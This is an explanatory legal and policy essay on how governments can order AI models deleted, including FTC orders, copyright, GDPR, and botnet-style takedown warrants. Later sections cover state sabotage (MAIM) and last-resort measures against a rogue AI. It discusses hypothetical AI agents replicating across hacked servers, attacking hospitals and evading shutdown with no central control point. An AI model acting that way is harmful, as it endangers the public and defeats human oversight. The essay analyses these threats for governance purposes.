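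Everalbum, the second company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever that could group pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum implied this feature was optional, when most users could not turn it off until April 2019, and that it used their photos to develop facial-recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, finalised in 2021, gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users, and required it to swear that it had done so.

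In 2022, the FTC used almost the same wording in an order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers. WW's Kurbo app tracked the weight of children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that it collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW had to destroy the models it had developed with that data and pay a $1.5 million penalty. According to the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the FTC could obtain the penalty because the case fell under a children's privacy law. They put the FTC's deadlines for destroying models at 90 days or less.

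The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside suppliers to look for suspected shoplifters in its stores. In one case, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an entry for "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC objected to how the company used the system, including its failure to test the system's accuracy or train staff properly. It did not allege that Rite Aid had collected the images unlawfully.

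The settlement, which the FTC announced in December 2023, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The company also had to delete the photos and videos and any "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". This may not have covered the suppliers' model that made the false matches, unless someone had trained it further on Rite Aid's images. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them and anything built from them, although those companies had not signed the settlement.

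The remedy became fairly routine under the Biden administration. Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements that used it between the Cambridge Analytica case and early 2025, including those with the security-camera company Ring and the education platform Edmodo.

### Why no court has tested the FTC's power

The FTC relied mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and does not mention models. Mintz reports Slaughter's view that the FTC may order deletion because it can order any remedy that reasonably fits the violation. The agency can also impose "fencing-in" relief, which goes beyond the unlawful conduct to prevent it from recurring.

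In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC seek injunctions, does not let it recover money from wrongdoers. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that "disgorgement" is a misleading name for deleting a model, because deletion controls what a company does in future and transfers no money. On this view, the FTC could still ask a court for deletion as an injunction. Reviewing the article for Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that some commissioners may have promoted deletion to replace the monetary remedy they had lost.

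The argument sounds reasonable, but no judge has had to rule on it in an FTC case. Cambridge Analytica did not contest the FTC's motion, and the other companies settled. Everalbum waived all rights to judicial review in its settlement. A court approved WW's settlement without deciding whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on a company that objected. Gesser and colleagues point out that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not order.

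A company has little reason to spend years in court defending a small or outdated model. The first serious legal challenge to a deletion order would therefore probably involve a model worth much more than the cost of litigation, and the FTC has not yet tried to make an unwilling owner delete such a model.

### The FTC's retreat from deletion

The agency's priorities changed under President Trump. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the settlement had banned Rytr from offering a tool for writing customer reviews, because people could use it to produce fake ones. The two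 remaining commissioners, both Republicans, concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

The Rytr order banned a service but did not require the company to delete a model. The reasoning for cancelling it would make it harder to seek deletion of a model on the basis of what users might do with it, but hardly affects cases in which a company trained a model on data it took by deception.

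A clearer sign that the FTC may be moving away from ordering deletion came on 30 March 2026, when Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained open, but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require any deletion. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes more recent AI settlements, which mostly concern false advertising and impose payments and bans on certain claims or lines of business.

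### What the OkCupid settlement required

On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. In 2014, OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy policy and that the companies then tried to conceal the sharing.

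Clarifai later deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, but the FTC did not order it to. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

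Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

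Twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, the outcome for the models may be the same as under a deletion order. But the OkCupid settlement doesn't define which models are covered, as the Everalbum order did for the models that company had to destroy. If Clarifai had used one of the deleted models to help build a newer one, the settlement would not determine whether the newer model also had to be deleted.

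### Destruction under copyright law

US copyright law explicitly allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "articles by means of which" someone could make more, such as printing plates and master tapes (17 U.S.C. § 503). The judge decides whether to issue such an order, so a claimant who wins the case may not get one.

Whether a model counts as a copy of a work depends largely on whether people can get the work out of it. The law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. If a model outputs the full lyrics of a song on request, its weights arguably contain a copy of the song. The argument is much weaker if a model was trained on a million novels but cannot reproduce a page of any of them.

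In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether an AI model contained copies of its training data. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. A week earlier, in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce the pictures used to train it. The courts applied different laws to different evidence, so both rulings can be right. Neither court ordered anyone to destroy a model.

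In the United States, a model may also be lawful because training it was fair use. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on authors' books but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but its models stayed in service.

In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) gives this case as an example where deletion would probably be disproportionate. A court that agreed could still award damages or require OpenAI to block outputs that reproduce the articles.

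### Erasure under data-protection law

European data-protection authorities can order a company to erase personal data it processed unlawfully. Lee reports that in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said such an order could in some circumstances extend to "the AI model itself".

The board's opinion is narrower than the FTC's wording in one respect. If nobody is reasonably likely to be able to extract personal data from the finished model, the model counts as anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to its later use. A company could therefore break the law when it trains a model and still be allowed to keep it, whereas the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would require the company to destroy it. The board also expects authorities to choose a proportionate measure. In 2023, the Italian authority let ChatGPT return without requiring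 OpenAI to delete or retrain anything.

In January 2025, South Korea's data-protection authority found that the payment service KakaoPay had sent data on about 40 million users to the Chinese company Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that estimated how likely a customer was to run out of money. The authority ordered Alipay to destroy the model. As in the Cambridge Analytica case, the model had a single purpose and depended on unlawfully obtained data, so deleting it was easier to justify than deleting a general-purpose chatbot would be.

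### When one per cent of the data is unlawful

A hypothetical company sells a speech-transcription model trained on ten million recordings. Of these, 100,000 (1 per cent) came from a game that recorded children without their parents' consent. Training cost $2 million and took a month. The model has earned $600,000 a month for 20 months, including $150,000 a month from makers of children's apps.

The company trains a small test model without the game recordings. The error rate does not rise for adults, but it rises from 8% to 20% for children. The recordings, which make up one per cent of the data, therefore hardly matter to most customers but matter a great deal to those who make children's apps.

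| Remedy | Cost to the company | What happens to the benefit of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | $2 million to train a replacement, plus $600,000 in sales lost during the month it takes | Gone |
| Retraining, with deletion after 90 days | $2 million | Gone after 90 days |
| Machine unlearning | From $100,000 to $2 million, depending on how the company trained the model | Mostly gone, but hard to prove |
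| Ban on sales to makers of children's apps | $150,000 a month | Stays in the model, but the company can't sell it to those customers |

An order to delete a model normally lets the company train a new one on lawful data. The main difference from an order to retrain is whether the company has time to train the replacement before deleting the original. A company given 90 days to delete its model might replace it without customers noticing, but if training took six months, customers would have to do without the model for three.

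Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model without retraining the whole model. In one method, the company has to divide its recordings into groups, say 20, before the first training run, then train a separate small model on each group and combine their answers. If all the children's recordings are in one group, it has to retrain only that small model, for about $100,000, but it saves nothing if they are spread across all 20. Another method adjusts the weights of the finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the recordings. This can be cheap, but traces may remain, and further training sometimes brings back what the company thought it had removed.

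For this company, retraining within 90 days seems fair. It costs $2 million, less than the $3 million the company has earned from makers of children's apps, which it keeps either way. But if training had cost $200 million, deletion would cost more than sixty times those earnings. A ban on sales to those app makers would then make more sense, perhaps until the company replaced the model anyway.

The FTC's standard wording requires deletion of the whole model if any unlawful data was used to build it, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under his alternative, as described in Jotwell, the first question is how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, deletion might be justified, depending on how culpable the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause, and whether unlearning or filtering would work instead.

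### Lee's criticism of deletion orders

Lee argues that regulators use one name for two remedies. Ordering a model's deletion because of the data used to build it resembles taking away a wrongdoer's profits, while ordering it because of the harm the model does in use resembles a product recall. In her view, both are often unsuitable.

Her main example is Rite Aid, which was not in the business of developing models, so an order to delete any that came from its images probably did not hurt its business. Staff had searched and reported customers on weak evidence, and Rite Aid had put most of the cameras in areas where white people were not the largest group. Deleting a model would not have changed either practice. The five-year ban on facial recognition and the monitoring requirements for other biometric systems addressed the company's behaviour more directly.

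Lee also worries that deleting a model could harm the wrong people. A data broker might lie to a developer about where its data came from. If a regulator then had the developer's model deleted, the broker would lose nothing, while the developer and its customers would suffer, including businesses that had built products on the model and knew nothing about the data. She recommends working out the effects on everyone who relies on a model before choosing a remedy, and considering ordinary injunctions first. For example, if hiring software rejects people over a certain age, a court can forbid age discrimination and order interviews for the applicants the software rejected.

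Defenders of deletion orders reply that milder remedies don't deter large companies. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who now runs the Signal Foundation, says that fines are trivial to such companies and that "the data and the models are where the money is". Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, adds that the threat of deletion gives companies a reason to record where their data came from. A company that can't show which models used the unlawful data may have to delete more of them.

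Kaminski's reply in Jotwell criticises Wilf-Townsend's test. One advantage of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy, and a test based on the value of the data would bring the pricing problem back. In the transcription example, a regulator would need the company's sales figures and the results from its test model, and the company would have an incentive to present both favourably.

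Lee's objection about innocent customers is strong for a model on which thousands of other products depend. It is weaker for the FTC's orders so far, most of which have been against companies that gathered the data themselves. A transition period would also protect many customers. Her point about Rite Aid is harder to answer, and is a reason for regulators to find out whether a company has a model worth deleting before they present deletion as a punishment. Lee accepts that deletion can be right if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

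### How anyone knows that a model is gone

To confirm deletion, the FTC relies mainly on the company's word. Everalbum, which changed its name to Paravision, dealt with the deletion in one sentence of its compliance report, about a year after the order. It said it had submitted its sworn statements on time, confirming that it had deleted everything the order covered. After destroying the models, the company continued to sell facial-recognition technology, which it says was not trained on data from the Ever app.

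Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, which is a serious deterrent to the signer. The Everalbum order also lets the FTC demand records within ten days, interview employees who agree, and pose as a customer. But these checks work best if officials already suspect something.

A company can show that it deleted a particular file but not that no other copy exists. An engineer may have left a copy on a backup drive or an old laptop. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights before the deletion and search the company's servers for it afterwards. This would find only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. An order also cannot retrieve copies held by people it does not bind.

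Derived models make deletion orders even harder to enforce. Gesser and colleagues note that the output of one model often serves as input for another, so one unlawful data set can affect a whole chain. Investigators can test whether a surviving model is unusually accurate on the deleted data, which would suggest that it learned from that data. A negative result is only weak evidence that it did not, because training on data can improve a model without leaving a detectable trace. Outsiders may also be unable to run the test once the company has destroyed the data, as the order requires. An independent expert could keep a sealed sample for this purpose, although people whose data the company took unlawfully might reasonably object.

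Companies must sometimes keep material they have been ordered to delete. Everalbum, for example, could retain anything it needed as evidence in litigation, as long as it told the FTC what it had kept and why, and deleted it once it no longer had to keep it.

### Destroying a model because it is dangerous

All the government orders described so far were issued over how a company obtained or used data. None required a company to destroy a model because the model itself was too dangerous to exist, and there is very little precedent for such an order. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", but that was its own decision. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide asked a Florida court to order the destruction of models behind the chatbot service Character.AI, partly because she considered the product dangerous. A provider can meet the EU AI Act's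 definition of a recall by taking an AI system out of service, although some commentators have read the EU's recall power as a power to have systems destroyed.

The two kinds of order also need different evidence. To order a model deleted over its data, an authority has to establish what data went into it, but doesn't have to show that the model is harmful. To order a model destroyed as dangerous, the authority has to predict what it might do or what someone might do with it, whether or not the data was lawful.

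If a model was deleted because its training data was unlawful, retraining on lawful data solves the problem. But a company that destroys a model because of its dangerous hacking abilities can use the same data and code to build another, so an effective order would also have to restrict training. Such an order would start to resemble the ban on more capable systems that the four nonprofits want from a court in San Francisco.

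Disabling a dangerous model is usually better than deleting it. Disabling stops the harm just as quickly, keeps the weights for investigators, and lets the authority reverse a mistake. It also avoids a dispute over compensation for destroyed property. The best argument for deletion is that someone could steal the stored weights, or that the company could quietly start using them again. An authority worried about either risk could require the company to move the only remaining copy to a computer without an internet connection, and order its deletion only after investigators have finished with it.

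## Takedown, seizure and sabotage by the state

A deletion order, like most of the measures described so far, needs a company to carry it out. A government can also act directly on the machines. Police already do this against botnets, with a judge's permission and mostly within their own borders. Some strategists expect states to sabotage AI projects in rival countries, where no judge could authorise it.

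### The Coreflood order of 2011

Coreflood was a malicious program that recorded keystrokes on Windows computers and helped its operators steal from bank accounts. Each infected computer regularly contacted a control server for instructions. The Department of Justice believed that Coreflood had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade, and that its operators still controlled hundreds of thousands.

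On 12 April 2011, the US Department of Justice sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut and obtained a temporary restraining order. Agents also had warrants to seize five control servers and 29 domain names. The restraining order let the government replace the control servers with its own. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the replacement server sent a command that stopped the Coreflood malware from running.

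The order allowed little more than that. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep repeating the command. They sent no commands to computers abroad and did not collect the owners' files. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood could opt out. The U.S. government told the court in its *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that the FBI would uninstall the program only for owners who agreed in writing.

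The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and a notice to pass on to them. It directly contacted the organisations it could identify, including about 20 hospital and health-care companies, five banks and a police department.

By 22 April, daily requests from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, where computers never received the stop command. Much of the effect therefore probably came from seizing the control servers, which kept Coreflood from updating itself and gave antivirus companies time to catch up.

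The government relied on 18 U.S.C. § 2521, a law against illegal interception of communications. It lets a court issue a restraining order or "take such other action" as is needed to prevent a continuing and substantial injury. Granick (2011), in *Court Authorizes U.S. Gov’t to Kill Zombies*, noted that no court had ever interpreted this provision and that Coreflood's operators were unlikely to contest it. They never appeared in court. In 2017, the Department of Justice cited the same section against another botnet, Kelihos, in its *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion*.

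### PlugX and the Rule 41 warrants

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants. A judge could normally authorise searches only in one federal district, which made it hard to act against a botnet that covered the country. An amendment that took effect in December 2016 lets one judge authorise remote searches in many districts if three conditions hold:

- investigators are looking into a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), which makes it a crime to damage computers by hacking;
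- the computers have been "damaged without authorization"; and
- they are in five or more districts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes a companion change for devices whose location investigators do not know.

The FBI used the five-district provision against PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal files. French police had gained access to the server that controlled one version of PlugX, which included a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect legitimate files. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

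The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* describes a narrow permission. For 14 days, the FBI could obtain an infected computer's internet address and command the PlugX malware to delete itself and its files. The FBI could not copy the owner's documents, change other software or take any equipment.

Owners learned of the operation only afterwards. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, because early publicity could have let the hackers alter PlugX. It then announced the operation on its website and asked internet providers to pass copies of the warrant on to owners. An owner whose provider ignored the request might never have found out. By contrast, the FBI asked the owners of computers infected with Coreflood before removing anything.

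Later operations depended less on the malware's own commands. In April 2026, the FBI wrote commands to repair the settings of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*). Owners could undo the changes by resetting their routers. In November, the FBI and its partners removed malware from more than 100 servers (Department of Justice, *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026).

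### Would such a warrant cover copies of an AI model?

Suppose that copies of an AI agent are running on 3,000 hacked servers across the United States and attacking hospitals. Each server holds its own copy of the model. To get a warrant like the one for PlugX, the FBI would have to deal with five issues:

1. It needs evidence of a crime under section 1030(a)(5), which requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If a criminal installed the copies, this is easy to show. If the agent spread by itself and nobody wanted it to, there may be no such crime. Ballard Spahr (2026) expects prosecutors to face this problem, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may offer no clear answer. A warrant requires only probable cause, though, and early in an attack the FBI could rarely rule out a human culprit.
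2. The servers must count as damaged. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An agent that alters files or crowds out the owner's software would qualify.
3. The servers must be in at least five districts, which is almost certain with 3,000 of them.
4. The judge must accept that deleting a model counts as seizing it. The PlugX warrants treated malware as an instrument of crime and its deletion as a seizure, and the weights of an attacking agent would fit the same description. Agents could also copy the weights first as evidence.
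5. The FBI needs a way to delete the copies. PlugX had a delete command, but a model's weights contain nothing of the kind. Unless the program around the model accepts outside instructions, the FBI would have to find another way into each server and make sure it did not break anything the owner depends on.

The reasoning therefore applies fairly well to copies on hacked machines, but not to most other copies, because the owners of the machines have agreed to run them.

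| Where the copy runs | Would a PlugX-type warrant fit? | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked computers in five or more US districts | Probably, if a person seems to be behind the attack | Owners, if they find and remove it |
| A cloud account that a criminal pays for | No, because nobody has damaged the server | An ordinary warrant or a court order to the cloud company |
| The computer of someone who downloaded an open-weight model | No | A warrant for that computer, if there is evidence of a crime |
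| Hacked computers abroad | No | Police in that country |

The civil law used against Coreflood would not fill these gaps, because it concerns the interception of communications. It might cover an agent that steals passwords in transit, but it would be hard to apply to one that wipes hospital records.

Finding the copies of an AI system could be harder than getting a warrant to seize them. Computers infected with Sality, a botnet that began in 2003, passed commands directly to one another, so police could not stop it by seizing one server. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes the botnet's long survival to this design. According to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the operation that disrupted it had the security company CrowdStrike and its partners interfere with the connections between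 the computers, while police in four countries acted against domain names.

Copies of an agent could be scattered in a similar way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that a group of unregistered copies has no central point where anyone could shut it down. Sality shows that police can disrupt such a network, but Sality could not invent its own countermeasures, as a capable agent might. Perez adds that harm can continue while investigators look for a way to intervene, however quickly the court acts.

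### Forfeiture of hardware

Forfeiture gives the government ownership of property connected with a crime. Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence, so it comes too late to stop a running system. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself and does not need a conviction. It must show that the property was more likely than not connected with a crime, but with a warrant it can seize the property before the court decides the case.

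Seizing hardware would work well against a criminal who owns many servers. It works less well when the servers are rented, because a cloud company that knew nothing of the crime can claim its machines back, and taking them would cut off its other customers. Like cutting the power, seizure stops only what runs on that hardware.

### Police action across borders

The FBI sent the PlugX delete command only to American computers. In the Coreflood case, it passed the addresses of infected foreign computers to the police in each country. This restraint follows from international law, which bars police from enforcing the law in another country without that country's consent.

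The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends giving police more resources for takedowns, because police operations tend to be more transparent than military or covert ones and less likely to provoke other governments. This approach suits criminals whom the foreign government also wants to stop, but it does not help against an AI project backed by that government.

### The proposal for deterrence by sabotage

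*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. According to the paper, a state that built such a system could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try.

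The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and it sets out the steps by which a state might escalate. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. How the ban applies depends on the step.

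| Step | Likely position in international law |
|---|---|
| Spying on a project | No general ban, though it breaks the target country's own laws |
| Covertly spoiling a training run | Often unlawful interference, but probably not force unless it causes serious damage |
| Openly attacking a data centre by cyber means | Probably force, if it physically damages the equipment |
| Bombing a data centre | Force |
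| Wider hostilities | Force |

The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be. A policy of deterring other states by threatening to bomb their data centres would therefore be legally doubtful even if no attack took place. The court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, so a government that believed a rival's AI project threatened its survival could at least argue that attacking it was lawful.

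### What Stuxnet and Osirak suggest

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, malware that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that Stuxnet was a use of force but records disagreement among its experts about whether it was also an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond in self-defence.

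Stuxnet delayed Iran but did not deter it, partly because Iran did not know at first why its machines were failing. The MAIM proposal, set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, has a similar problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* favors attacks that leave few traces, since training runs often go wrong anyway, but a threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. A state whose training run failed because of an ordinary bug might also blame a rival and retaliate. The paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they allow inspections. Inspections would help reveal which projects are dangerous, but might not show why a particular run failed.

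The usual precedent for physical attacks is Israel's bombing in June 1981 of Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Iraq then put more effort into a secret enrichment programme. An AI project is harder to hide if it needs enormous data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one.

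*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that well-funded projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The MAIM proposal would have states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. But the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 because it wanted better defences.

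Rivals also have a reason to attack early, when they have the least evidence that a project is dangerous, and this adds to the instability. Once a model is finished, its owner can store copies elsewhere, so destroying the data centre achieves much less.

### Enforcing a treaty against prohibited training

A treaty could replace some of these threats with agreed rules. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because they think states would break it unless someone threatened force. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that includes such a threat.

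The draft describes a hypothetical coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above a set amount of computing power and monitor large groups of AI chips. If a country trained a prohibited model, members would normally try measures such as sanctions first. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, even against a country that had not joined.

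The draft justifies these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Israel made a similar argument about Osirak, and the Security Council rejected it. Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an armed attack, and perhaps nobody knows what the finished model would do. Treaty members could give inspections and seizures of their own chips a stronger legal basis by agreeing to them in advance, but they could not waive the rights of a country outside the treaty.

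The UN Security Council could authorise action against a country's AI project, provided none of its five permanent members used its veto. It set a precedent in 1991, when it ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction under international supervision. In practice, the Council could act against a small state but not against the United States or China, which can veto it and have most of the computing power.

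Critics can object that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre might start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Supporters answer that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, and that a credible threat of a strike makes it less likely that one will be needed. How convincing this is depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that superintelligence would kill everyone.

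### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

A state that wants to sabotage another state's AI project must know which project to target. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers a harder case, in which an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The paper examines three measures that a state could in principle take quickly by itself.

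A state could try to disable AI systems with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a wide area. In 1962, an American test above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to stop AI systems would also threaten power grids and hospitals, and it could affect countries that had not agreed to it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States has ratified, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

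Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive, but no single government controls all the networks. A shutdown would cut off copies of the AI from each other without stopping those already running, and defenders would lose their own means of communication. Vox quotes Vermeer as complaining that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

The remaining measure is to release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. It would have to enter other people's computers, often in other countries, and might cause damage. In 2003, someone released a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch, but the new worm's traffic overloaded many networks.

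A government might plead necessity, a doctrine that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if nothing else would prevent a grave and imminent danger. In a classic example from 1967, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a foreign oil tanker that had run aground off its coast, to burn the oil. No state protested, but the ship was already lost and the crew had left. Necessity does not excuse an act that seriously harms another state's essential interests, so it is unlikely to excuse an electromagnetic pulse or a worldwide shutdown.

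Officials might also have to act before they knew who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials advised the president on a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until about a week of game time had passed. During that week, a drastic measure could have hit the wrong target or started a war with a country that had done nothing.

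Prevention looks more attractive than takedown, seizure or sabotage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) predicts that shutting down a rogue AI would be fairly straightforward while it remains in data centres, but much harder once it has reached personal computers. It recommends finding and fixing security flaws on a large scale beforehand, which would make it harder for an AI to spread and would not require anyone's permission to attack computer systems.

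## Constitutional and procedural limits on these powers

An American company that receives an order from the US government can ask a court to cancel the order or make the government pay for the damage. It has four main arguments: the agency did not justify its decision, the company had no hearing, the order restricts speech, or the government has taken the company's property. A harsher order strengthens some of these arguments more than others. For example, an order to delete a system makes the case for a hearing much stronger but may do little for the free-speech claim.

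Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, assess the first three arguments but not property. They focus on licensing AI models and classifying AI research, so their conclusions apply only partly to shutdown orders. They are most confident about a preliminary issue, whether an agency has the authority to act at all. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. They have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system, but a court might not apply it to an order that halts one model for two weeks.

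### Reasoned decisions and the drilling moratorium

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must examine the relevant data, explain how the facts led to its decision, and consider obvious alternatives. If officials skipped this work, a company can win its challenge without proving that its product is safe.

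The Interior Department lost a case on this ground after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. On 28 May, the department imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, and other companies sued. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010).

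Feldman found that the department's safety report discussed the difficulty of drilling beyond 1,000 feet but never mentioned 500 feet. The report did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The department also had not considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

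In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the environmental lawyer David Guest argued that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. This is a good argument for machines that share a design, as copies of an AI model do, so officials could halt every copy because of a fault in one. They would have more trouble defending an order against every model that cost over $100 million to train, unless they had evidence that models above that cost were dangerous. An order against all models with a specific dangerous capability, such as completing a certain kind of cyberattack, would be easier to defend in court.

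A company subject to a narrow order may complain that officials have singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment. Mark and Scher think such a claim is highly unlikely to succeed against an AI regulator, but they advise regulators to document why they treated one developer differently.

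The drilling companies gained little from winning in court. On 12 July, the department replaced the moratorium with one of the same scope, supported by a fuller explanation and more evidence. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), the Fifth Circuit then dismissed the government's appeal as moot, so it never decided whether the first moratorium had been arbitrary. Judge James Dennis dissented, arguing that the court had a duty to decide.

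The second moratorium came only 20 days after the injunction, and officials had told the industry that another one was coming. One executive took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. Feldman later held the government in contempt and awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in fees and costs. The appeals court reversed this too. Writing for the court in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Southwick (2013) explained that the injunction had not forbidden a new moratorium. The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early.

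An AI company that wins on this ground could likewise face a better-written order within weeks. The argument is least useful against a short access restriction, which may end before a judge rules. It is more useful against deletion, because the company can ask for a stay while it still has the model, and officials must explain why disabling or retraining the model would not be enough.

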